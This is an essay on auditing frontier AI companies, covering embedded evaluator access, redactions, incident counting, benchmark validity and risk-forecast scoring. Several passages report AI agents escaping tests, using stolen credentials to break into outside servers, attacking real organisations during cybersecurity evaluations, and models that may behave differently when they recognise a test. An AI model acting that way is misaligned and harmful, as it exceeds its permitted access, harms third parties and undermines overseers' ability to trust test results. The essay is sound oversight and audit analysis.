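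To check claims about culture, such as that employees can raise concerns freely, an auditor needs to interview people in several departments, preferably including former employees. Interviews are good for learning that a procedure exists only on paper, or which document to ask for next, but they are much worse for measuring quantities. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that in informal polls on Anthropic's internal chat, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and a company does not speed up as much as its individual employees do.

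### PwC's clean opinion on Facebook

The weakest common form of evidence is the company's own statement that something is true. A privacy case from the 2010s shows that a favourable audit opinion based on such statements can provide little assurance.

In 2011 Facebook settled charges by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that it had misled people about the privacy of their information. The settlement required an outside professional to assess Facebook's privacy programme every two years for 20 years, and Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC. In its assessment covering the two years to February 2017, PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working well enough to give reasonable assurance that they protected users' information. In December 2015, during that period, the *Guardian* had reported that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica was using data on millions of Facebook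 users without their knowledge. Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people were affected.

PwC gave an opinion on an assertion by Facebook's management that the privacy programme was effective, using criteria specific to Facebook. The opinion could be correct by those criteria and still give users very little information about what outside developers were doing with their data.

In 2019 the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion and imposed a stricter order. Assessors must now gather facts, take samples and run tests themselves, and must not rely primarily on management's assertions. The FTC can also approve or remove the assessor. An AI auditor could easily repeat PwC's mistake. If a safety manager says the company tests every model before release, and the auditor only gets that statement in writing and files it, the auditor has not checked whether the tests took place.

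### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, with different kinds of evidence each time. In a 2025 pilot, it examined one on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models. METR (2025) noted that the public version contained much of the evidence Anthropic cited, including test results and observations of models already in use. METR had also measured some of the models itself, for other purposes. Outsiders could therefore follow a good part of the argument without trusting either organisation.

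METR's critical review, in May 2026, of Anthropic's February argument about AI automating research was harder for outsiders to check. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic's argument relied substantially on internal tests, internal monitoring and a staff survey that the public could see only in summary. METR had seen some of this material in other work with Anthropic, and tried to mark every place where it influenced the review. It did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave the material out. METR could reach a negative verdict with limited access because finding a gap in an argument takes much less evidence than showing that a company is safe, so a favourable verdict based on the same access would have deserved less trust.

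METR's work with OpenAI has come with other restrictions. METR (2026) began its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by disclosing that it had worked under a nondisclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. It then listed what OpenAI had provided, including a version of the model without guardrails. This arrangement looks like AAL-1, and the disclosure lets readers take OpenAI's influence over the text into account.

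METR's Frontier Risk Report covered four developers, and any company could withdraw partway through for any reason. Readers therefore cannot assume that a company with something embarrassing to hide would have stayed in. METR also let companies remove non-public information, and disclosed a removal only where it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so companies removed some interesting supporting details without notice to readers.

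METR's November 2026 assessment of how fast Anthropic is improving its models shows why internal access matters. Anthropic had published an estimate that progress was 1.7 times as fast as before, according to Infobae. METR got 1.9 on the same kind of index because it included models that Anthropic had not released. METR's overall estimate was that progress was about twice as fast, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. An outsider with only the public models would have lacked the most recent evidence.

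Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* also reports that METR's own team was uncertain and partly divided. METR acknowledged that Anthropic's redactions force the public to trust METR's judgement more than would be ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive, and that helping other developers speed up would worsen the risks METR worries about. This is a decent reason not to publish the evidence, but a weaker one for withholding it from a second evaluator or a government institute, which could then say whether METR had read it correctly.

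### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI invited outsiders to investigate. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, did so and published their findings in late August.

The investigators had little time on site. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that they initially had two days and that OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they "had to heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having much worse judgement and reliability than human researchers. Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident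 or hard to understand, or left out key details.

The investigation was still valuable. Tomek Korbak, OpenAI's main technical contact for it, credited the investigators with revealing the scale of the incident. However, the findings are more reliable about what happened than about what didn't. The investigators could check a message between two agents by reading it, but nobody would know to look for an important message that their AI readers had missed.

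Auditors will increasingly face this problem, because AI agents produce records much faster than people can read them. An auditor that uses AI to read the records should also have people read a random sample of them, and report how often the AI missed something. If people find 50 suspicious messages in the sample and the AI flagged 35 of them, it probably missed about 30% of those in the rest of the records too. Using a different developer's models to read the records would also help, since a model from the audited company might share the blind spots of the agents under investigation.

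### The embedded assessments at Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies announced longer arrangements in late 2026. Anthropic has three tiers of evaluators, according to Reuters. METR is the only evaluator in the third, where six of its staff have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal access as the company's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR staff as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks.

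OpenAI has made separate agreements with four organisations. Thezvi quotes many of the terms, UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* describes Apollo's access, and Transluce has published its own terms. The table compares the agreements, with a dash where these accounts don't settle a point.

| Arrangement and subject | Staff and time | Systems and records | Whom they may talk to | Attestation and redaction | Right to publish |
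|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, tier 1: SecureBio, on the chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | – | Material for a narrow investigation | – | – | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Anthropic, tier 2 | – | More than tier 1 | – | Evaluators can publicly challenge redactions | Without approval |
| Anthropic, tier 3: METR, on risks, incidents and practices | Six people | Most internal tools; no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Employees generally | Redactions only in narrow, predefined categories; METR can publicly challenge them | Without approval |
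| OpenAI: Apollo, on whether models work covertly against their developers | Six people, four months | Selected models, code, training data and monitoring records | Employees OpenAI has authorised | Attestation or independent proof needed for what employees say; OpenAI can redact confidential evidence | Two reports |
| OpenAI: METR, on misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | – | Versions of the model from that run, with training, test and monitoring records | – | OpenAI can redact confidential information | After redaction |
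| OpenAI: Transluce, on the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts, safety documents | Researchers OpenAI has approved | OpenAI can request redaction of non-public information | Nothing about internal-only models |
| OpenAI: Goodfire, on monitoring and debugging training runs | – | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | – | OpenAI can redact confidential information | Some findings; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

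METR's position at Anthropic is the strongest of the seven. It probably meets Brundage and colleagues' definition of AAL-2, with some features of AAL-3. METR cannot see model architecture by default. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks, because evaluators may also work for other companies, though Anthropic says it will generally try to share details of the architecture where the stakes justify it. Even METR staff on other projects with Anthropic have no access to the six evaluators' work. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it also means that the six cannot show doubtful evidence to most of the colleagues best placed to spot a mistake.

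Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Krell told Global Security Mag that the comparison works against Anthropic, because supervision of large banks involves teams of examiners, rotating staff and decades of experience. METR also works by invitation and lacks the legal authority that bank examiners have.

Anthropic's terms are not better than OpenAI's in every respect. SecureBio needs Anthropic's permission to publish anything, whereas OpenAI has agreed not to demand redactions from Apollo just because a finding is unfavourable. Reuters also reported that both companies initially sought significant control over what outsiders could publish, and that Anthropic became more open during the talks.

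Two of OpenAI's terms could greatly affect what the public learns. One concerns attestation, a formal statement by the company that a piece of information is true. Apollo can't publish what it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Attestation has some value, because it stops an evaluator from presenting gossip as fact and puts the company on record. But if an employee told Apollo that a monitoring system had been switched off for a month, and Apollo couldn't confirm this independently, OpenAI would have to attest to its own failure before Apollo could publish it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could disclose that and explain how it limits its conclusions, but readers still wouldn't learn what the employee had said.

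The other term stops Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though Transluce will have access to at least one. A frontier company's most capable models are often unreleased, and METR's figure for Anthropic rose when it included unreleased models. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, including those about internal models.

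### Altman's promise of employee-like access

On 12 September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. The November agreements keep part of that promise by placing outsiders inside OpenAI, but Transluce says its own access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, objects in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that only two of the four assessors seem to be really allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to inform OpenAI before they can have a substantive conversation. OpenAI acknowledged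 in a footnote, reported by Mother Jones, that METR's assignment will be "less expansive" than the alignment assessment METR had proposed in October.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. It also has a process for providing official statements about things assessors learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

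This reply has some merit. Apollo will see source code and training records that many OpenAI employees presumably never see, and those may matter more than Slack for a narrow question about one training run. But access to Slack matters a good deal for one of Apollo's four claims, that no model has attempted subversion during internal use. If a model did something odd that no monitor flagged, the only trace might be a message from one puzzled engineer to another.

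ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presents the agreements as supporting its commitments under the White House Accord. The Accord asks only for an independent outside assessor, so the agreements can satisfy it and still fall short of the employee-like access Altman promised. An auditor should judge the two promises separately. Since OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase, a fair verdict on Altman's promise as of the end of November 2026 would be "not kept so far".

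### The dismissed researchers

An auditor with access to employees learns little from them if they are afraid to talk. Critics of OpenAI's terms point to the October 2026 dismissal of three safety researchers, Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, and gave him nothing in writing. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he added that "talking to METR was my job". He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to suggest that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. In a letter reported in Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers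 in dispute over AI risks*, the three said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

OpenAI gives a very different account in its statement, printed in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company says a thorough investigation found that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the breach went beyond what they described in their letter. It also says it does not dismiss people for raising concerns and had encouraged these three to do so.

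Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not said exactly what the researchers did. A company is entitled to dismiss someone who leaks its secrets, and it may have good reasons not to discuss the details. But much of the damage to an auditor's work is the same whoever is right, because employees know that three colleagues involved in the Hugging Face investigation lost their jobs and that at least one was told his contact with METR was the reason. They don't know what contact with outsiders is allowed.

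OpenAI could fix some of this without conceding anything about the dismissals. It could publish a rule on what employees may tell an assessor, and promise in writing not to punish anyone for answering questions within it. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would also help. An auditor who gets none of these should treat reassuring interviews as weak evidence, because frightened employees may give the same answers as satisfied ones.

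### What the audit report must state

A reader can only judge a verdict by knowing the conditions behind it, so every audit report should state at least:

1. *Scope*: which claims, models, versions and dates the auditor examined, and which it left out.
2. *Level*: how confident each conclusion is, and which conclusions rest on the company's own statements.
3. *Refusals*: what the auditor asked to see, what the company declined to show, and why.
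4. *Redactions*: what kind of information the company removed, and whether the auditor thinks the removal was justified.
5. *Expiry*: the date or event after which nobody should rely on the conclusion.

A company's refusal to give an auditor access should have consequences as well as being reported. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. Financial auditors who can't get enough evidence qualify their opinion or decline to give one. An auditor of an AI company might write that it could not confirm that a safeguard works because the company would not let it test the safeguard. The company should be able to dispute this before a neutral body, since auditors can ask for things they don't need.

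Redactions are easier to judge if the company and the auditor agree beforehand on which kinds of information may be redacted, as Anthropic and METR did. The auditor should also let the company read a draft and correct factual mistakes, and should disclose any resulting changes to its conclusions. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR sent the companies a draft a week ahead to notify them, not to seek their approval.

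The expiry date should depend on what the auditor examined. A finding about a company's board may hold for a year. A finding about a model's safeguards can become misleading within days, if the company changes a filter or gives the model a new tool. Brundage and colleagues therefore want periodic audits for the organisation, new reviews after major releases or serious incidents, and automatic monitoring for whatever changes fastest. A short opinion that meets all these requirements, about an invented company, might read:

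> We checked whether the company tested its model for cyberattack skills before releasing it on 1 March 2027, as its safety framework requires. We conclude with moderate assurance that it did. We reran 12 of its 40 tests and read the release records, but we relied on the company's statement that the 40 were the only tests it ran. The company refused us access to two internal versions, citing security, and we draw no conclusion about them. It also removed one paragraph of evidence from this report, and we consider the removal justified. This conclusion lapses on 1 March 2028, or earlier if the company changes the model, its tools or its safeguards.

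## Measuring whether safety work has reduced risk

An auditor can measure whether safety work has reduced a common harm by counting how often the harm happened before and after. A town that gives away smoke alarms, for example, can compare its house fires before and after. Auditors can't do this for the catastrophes that AI companies wrote their safety frameworks to prevent, because no AI model has yet caused one. That could be because the safety work was effective, because the risk was always tiny, or because everyone was lucky.

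### How little a clean record proves

Say that a company has the same probability *p* of causing a catastrophe in every year, and that one year doesn't affect the next. One company operating for one year makes one company-year, and the chance of getting through *n* of them without a catastrophe is $(1-p)^n$. A high value of *p* becomes hard to believe once it would have made the clean record very unlikely. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%:

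$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The last step works because $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$ when *p* is small. This gives the rule of three, which states that after *n* company-years with no events, the 95% upper bound on the yearly rate is about 3/*n*.

Ten companies operating for three years make 30 company-years. If none of them causes a catastrophe in that time, the 95% upper confidence bound on the risk is about 10% per company per year, which is too high to be reassuring. Showing that the risk is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 company-years without a catastrophe, or 300 years for ten companies. If a programme then halved the risk, it would take 600 catastrophe-free years in total even to lower the bound to 1 in 2,000.

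Even these figures are optimistic. Models change so fast that a safe year with an old one is weak evidence that its successor will be safe. Companies also copy one another's methods and can miss the same risks, so clean records from ten companies may be only slightly better evidence than a clean record from one.

### Why incident counts mislead

Smaller incidents happen often enough to count, but a count only includes the ones somebody found. Imagine that a company's true incidents fall from 100 a year to 70, while better monitoring raises the share it detects from 40% to 80%:

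$$100 \times 0.40 = 40, \qquad 70 \times 0.80 = 56$$

The company has become safer even though its recorded incidents have risen by 40%. It could have lowered that number by cutting its monitoring budget, because it would have detected fewer incidents.

The number of known cases in which Anthropic's Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests was zero in mid-July 2026, three by the end of that month and four by 9 September, although all four break-ins had happened by late July. The number rose because of a search for past cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company began to review 141,006 test runs two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April. Anthropic reached two of the three affected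 organisations, and neither had noticed anything. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, argues in a letter that nothing in Anthropic's account suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

The same events can defensibly be counted as three, six or 15, depending on the unit. The three incidents involved six test runs, four of them against the same organisation. In another run, a model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran.

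Published collections of incidents also depend on what someone chose to include. Anthropic (2026) describes the misuse cases in its September threat report as the most notable and novel ones, not typical ones, so comparing the number of cases in successive reports would mostly measure Anthropic's editorial choices. OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, classifies news of a company's risk report as an "incident or hazard", an entry the company would have avoided by publishing nothing.

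To correct for all this, an auditor has to record more than the total:

- what counts as one incident, fixed in advance, and how severe each one was
- the exposure, meaning how many test runs or conversations could have produced an incident
- when each incident happened and when somebody found it
- who found it, and by what method
- an estimate of the share of incidents that the search misses

Anthropic already publishes one count broken down by detection method. In the first half of 2026, it made 15,079 reports to the American clearing house for reports of child sexual abuse material, including 12,614 from matching files against known material and 2,018 from a classifier that recognises new material. If a company introduces such a classifier partway through a series, an auditor can exclude the classifier's reports and compare only those from methods used throughout.

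The share of incidents that a company misses is hard to estimate. An auditor can plant fake incidents in the logs and see how many the company catches, or have two teams search the same records separately. If one team finds 20 incidents, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists, the second team caught half of what the first team found. Its 15 incidents are therefore probably about half of the total, which would be about 30. This estimate is too low if both teams tend to miss the same kind of incident.

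The estimate also comes out too low if some records never reach either team. Anthropic's first scan missed a set of transcripts from tests that also turned out to have internet access. Anthropic found these transcripts in August, and they included the fourth incident, from January 2026. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, which revealed no further cases, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Anthropic made this search deliberately broad, and many of the transcripts presumably offered no chance of a break-in. Imperfect searching also weakens the rule of three. If a search catches only a fraction *d* of incidents, the upper bound rises from 3/*n* to about 3/(*nd*), so the bound doubles if the search catches half of them.

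### Substitutes for the missing harm

A near miss, in which a safeguard fails but no serious harm follows, can show where a disaster might come from. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers Anthropic uses to block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the logging of suspicious exchanges.

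Anthropic afterwards had a Claude model scan what the contractors had written, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards, and 62 came from neither. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 safeguard-testing transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. By the rule of three, a clean sample of 30 still allows for misuse in up to 10% of the safeguard-testing transcripts. This uncertainty is worrying because Anthropic also wrote that a malicious person could probably have got hired by one of its vendors to do this kind of testing.

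Near misses are a poor measure of risk, however, because nobody knows how many occur for each catastrophe. If a company's near misses fall from 20 to 10, its risk of catastrophe may have halved or hardly changed. The count also depends on whether employees report their own mistakes, so a company where people feel safe doing this may look worse than one where they don't.

An auditor could instead run the same attacks on a company's safeguards every six months and track how many succeed. This is a meaningful measure provided that the safeguards run wherever people use the model. Anthropic's classifiers could have passed every such test during the 11 months in which contractors' traffic bypassed them. So an auditor should also check that the safeguards cover every route to the model. A fixed set of attacks also becomes less informative as developers learn to block them.

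Models that recognise a test are harder to assess. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4.6 model and thought that this recognition might have weakened the test results. Anthropic's assessment had also missed some minor misbehaviour, and METR thought there might be more. Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't think anyone is looking. Steinhardt of Transluce objected that this doesn't let anyone anticipate problems. Both are right, and an auditor should compare test results with samples of ordinary use. If a model behaves well in tests and noticeably worse in the samples, the tests no longer predict much about its behaviour.

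For misuse, the most direct evidence comes from trials that measure how much a model adds to a novice's ability. Researchers randomly assign untrained people to groups and give them a harmless task that needs the same skills as a dangerous one. To measure the effect of safeguards, the trial needs three groups: one without the model, one with the normal model and one with the safeguards removed. If each group has 100 people, and 10, 12 and 25 of them succeed respectively, the model without safeguards adds 15 successes and the safeguards prevent 13 of them. But the remaining difference of two has a margin of error of about nine, so the trial can't show that the protected model is harmless. The harmless task may also be easier or harder than the real one, and a determined attacker has more time than a volunteer. By the time the results come out, the company may well have replaced the model.

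When there is no good way to measure something, companies ask experts or their own staff. METR's review of Anthropic's February argument about AI automating research shows how weak the resulting evidence can be. Anthropic had cited a survey of how people used its model. METR criticised the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and framing of the questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. Expert estimates are worth collecting if the experts give numbers and reasons, and commit to them before seeing one another's answers. These estimates cannot prove that a programme worked, because experts who have read the same company documents may all make the same mistake.

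### When outside work changed something

The substitute that I would expect to mislead least, an auditor might say, is a paper trail.

Evidence that safety work has reduced risk should include a dated finding, the company's release plan from before the finding, the decision that followed and a retest. The earlier plan is the most valuable, because it records what the company was going to do without the finding. Patricia Paskov of AVERI, the auditing research institute, described the process to NPR as a cycle of testing, fixes and more testing before a company decides whether to release a model. An auditor can follow one finding through that cycle.

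In one documented case, the British and American institutes found problems before release and developers then addressed them. In another, Anthropic discovered its fourth incident when it came across overlooked transcripts while assembling material to share with METR. Preparing for METR's review was enough to reveal the gap in Anthropic's own search. In April 2026, according to The Next Web, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had obtained a key to models they weren't supposed to use. These included Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models, which had been exposed for about two weeks without the biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. This case involved a tip rather than a test, but the link between the outside information and the fix is unusually clear.

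Other cases provide weaker evidence of reduced risk. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) responds to both that incident and three that Anthropic had found itself, so it is hard to tell which improvements resulted from the institute's report. METR's review of the February risk report was expected to lead Anthropic to revise the text, which would improve the report's argument without making any model safer.

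Records of test findings and fixes can also mislead. A company could leave a few easy flaws for testers to find, then publicise the fixes. A test that changes nothing may still have been worth doing if the model was fine and the company needed to know that. Outside testing can even have its largest effect before it starts, when staff fix problems they would be embarrassed for testers to find, and those problems never appear among the findings.

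### Testing whether a safety benchmark measures safety

Companies often support claims of progress with benchmarks, standard sets of questions or tasks that produce a score. A score can rise because safety work succeeded or because the new model is more capable overall. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to tell these apart. The title refers to presenting work as a contribution to safety when it adds little or none.

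Ren and colleagues first measured the general capability of 26 chat models. They took the models' scores on 12 ordinary benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put them on the same scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differed most. This combination captured about 71% of the variation, and each model's position on it became its capability score. Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by their score on a safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings as a percentage, from 100% for the same order to −100% for the reverse.

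For comparison, ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low. Their results for chat models include:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts; researchers use it to study how people can supervise stronger models | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
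| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions about people | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

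A company could therefore raise its scores on the first four by training a bigger model, without doing any safety work. More capable models tended to do worse on the last two, so a company that improves its sycophancy score while its models get more capable has probably done specific work to reduce sycophancy.

Whether a benchmark measures safety can depend on which of its questions are counted. BBQ, a test of social bias, has ambiguous questions, where the right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, and unambiguous ones, which its creators included to check reading ability. The correlation with models' general capabilities is −37.3% for the ambiguous questions and 76.8% for the unambiguous ones. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for reporting the unambiguous part as a safety measure.

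Some benchmarks with a high correlation are worth keeping. A model that makes fewer medical errors because it knows more medicine is safer for patients. The correlation only undermines the claim that safety work caused the improvement. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good. Random numbers would also have a correlation near zero.

The test also compares different models, whereas an auditor usually wants to know what one intervention did to one model. For example, Ren and colleagues examined a common measure of how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. The measure can isolate that quality when researchers compare techniques on a single model, but across models it correlates 95.5% with accuracy. An auditor can better estimate an intervention's effect by comparing the model's score with the usual score for models of that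 capability. If a company's safety score rises from 70 to 85, and other models as capable as its new one average 84, general progress explains 14 of the 15 points.

The published correlations come from old models, such as Llama 2 and Mixtral, and many of the 26 models belong to the same few families, so they are not independent observations. An auditor should recalculate the correlations with current models before relying on them. Most of the paper's authors worked at the Center for AI Safety and were openly sceptical of some popular research areas, but they published their code, so anyone who suspects bias can rerun the analysis.

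### Scoring a company's own risk estimates

A company that publishes estimates of its own risks gives an auditor something else to check. If the estimates are good, events should bear them out over time. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. An imaginary company might do as follows:

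| Event in the coming year | Stated probability | Happened | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider finds a way round most of the safeguards | 60% | Yes | 0.1600 |
| A model enters an outside system without permission | 5% | Yes | 0.9025 |
| A safeguard stays off unnoticed for a month | 10% | No | 0.0100 |
| Somebody steals a model's weights | 2% | No | 0.0004 |

The average score is 0.27, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Nearly all the error comes from one overconfident forecast. Four forecasts are far too few to judge a company by, but 40 a year would soon provide some evidence of its judgement.

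The score is useless for catastrophes themselves, because forecasts of 0.1% and 1% both score almost perfectly as long as nothing happens, though one risk is ten times the other. Companies therefore need to forecast events common enough to score, like those in the table. They should all answer the same questions, because a company can get an excellent score by choosing easy ones.

Real risk reports don't yet allow this, because they mostly use words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, rated four risks, and later disclosures bear on all of them:

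| Risk | Rating in February | What emerged later |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models | "Very low but not negligible" | Four break-ins during cybersecurity tests; Anthropic raised the rating to low in August |
| Automated research | "Very low" | METR agreed with the rating but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | "Very low but not negligible" | The 11-month gap in the classifiers; Anthropic now rates the February risk as low |
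| New chemical and biological weapons | "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" | Anthropic wrote in August that its models may significantly help relevant attackers, but do not meet a threshold it had since rewritten |

None of these events proves a rating wrong, because no catastrophe followed and, without numbers, we can't tell how many break-ins "very low" allows for. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had already used almost the same words for an earlier generation of models, so it is hard to tell whether the risk had changed in between.

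The events weaken some of the reasoning behind the ratings. The February report listed real-time classifiers among the protections against biological weapons while one large group of users was bypassing them. According to The Next Web, Anthropic has since acknowledged that it had not considered the contractors' platforms as a source of risk. The report, which focused on Opus 4.6, also relied on internal monitoring to limit sabotage. But an early version of that model had broken into an outside system in January, and Anthropic didn't find out until August.

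The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, asks why anyone should trust Anthropic to notice serious misbehaviour when it looked only after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic argues that the July cases were closer to an operational failure than to model misalignment, because it had told the models they had no internet access. It raised the sabotage rating because of greater uncertainty, but thought its own arguments probably still supported "very low". This is a fair defence of the rating but a much weaker defence of the monitoring, which failed to detect the break-ins, whatever the models' motives were. Thezvi also finds it odd that the reports don't treat cyberattacks as a main category of risk. As a result, there was no separate rating to test against the year's most striking events.

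Late discoveries complicate the scoring. An auditor who had scored the February report in June would have missed all four break-ins, so it is better to keep the questions open for at least a year and revise the scores when new evidence appears. Someone other than the company should also do part of the search for incidents, because a company that forecasts few incidents can otherwise improve its score by not looking for them.

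### Why it is so hard to assign credit

Even if an auditor could get perfect figures and found that incidents had fallen, it would still have to show that a particular programme caused the fall. This is very hard to do in the frontier AI industry.

There are too few AI companies for a comparison of their incident rates to give strong evidence that a safeguard works. If three of six companies adopt a safeguard that has no effect, they will still have the three lowest incident rates one time in 20 by chance, because there are 20 ways to choose three companies from six. Even that ranking, the strongest possible, only just meets the usual 5% standard of evidence. Companies also choose which safeguards to adopt, and the most careful ones will tend to adopt first, so any lower incident rates may be due to their general care rather than the safeguard.

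Comparing companies can understate a safeguard's effect because companies learn from one another. Suppose two companies each have 40 incidents a year. One develops a new safeguard and cuts its incidents to 20. The other reads about the method, copies part of it and falls to 30. The difference between them suggests that the safeguard prevented ten incidents, when it prevented 30 across both companies. Anthropic's review in July 2026, for example, started because of a disclosure by OpenAI, so Anthropic could not serve as an unaffected comparison for changes at OpenAI that summer.

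Companies also change many things at once. In response to the July incidents, Anthropic planned more monitoring of test transcripts, better investigation tools and stricter checks on its vendors. It was also replacing its models. The incidents involved three models, which behaved differently when they found signs that a target was real. The oldest, Opus 4.7, continued its attack. Mythos 5 considered that the target might be real, then concluded again that it was in a simulation. The newest, an internal test model, stopped. These differences may not reflect better training, because each model faced a different scenario, and Anthropic itself warned that this was not a controlled comparison.

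Researchers can run a controlled comparison within one company. They could put all three models through the same sealed scenario several hundred times and count how often each one stops. They could also switch on a new monitor for a random half of the runs. This would give solid evidence of how the training or the monitor affects behaviour in that scenario. Using these results to estimate the risk of catastrophe would still require an argument about how similar the scenario is to the situations that matter, and people can reasonably disagree about that.

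### A claim of contribution

An auditor can rarely defend a statement like "this programme cut catastrophic risk by 30%". It can often defend a claim that the programme contributed to a specific improvement, if it can answer four questions with evidence:

1. Did the programme produce something the company didn't already know or have?
2. Did the company change a decision, a model or a safeguard because of it, according to records from the time?
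3. Did the change work when somebody tested it again?
4. Was anyone else about to produce the same result?

The discovery of the fourth incident gives a good answer to the first question, because Anthropic had not known about the incident and found the overlooked transcripts because it was preparing material for METR. The answer to the second is also good, since Anthropic notified those affected and greatly widened its search. The third remains open until somebody shows that the wider search catches planted incidents. On the fourth, the incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months and had escaped a search designed to find incidents like it, which suggests that Anthropic would not have found it soon without METR. An auditor could therefore write that METR's review helped to uncover a break-in that Anthropic had missed, and that Anthropic searched more thoroughly as a result, but not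 that METR had made a catastrophe less likely by any particular amount.

An evaluator that makes 40 findings, four of which lead to changes, can easily exaggerate its influence by publicising only those four. The auditor should list all 40, with what the company did about each, and ask why the other 36 led to no changes. Some will have been wrong or trivial, and the company will have ignored others.

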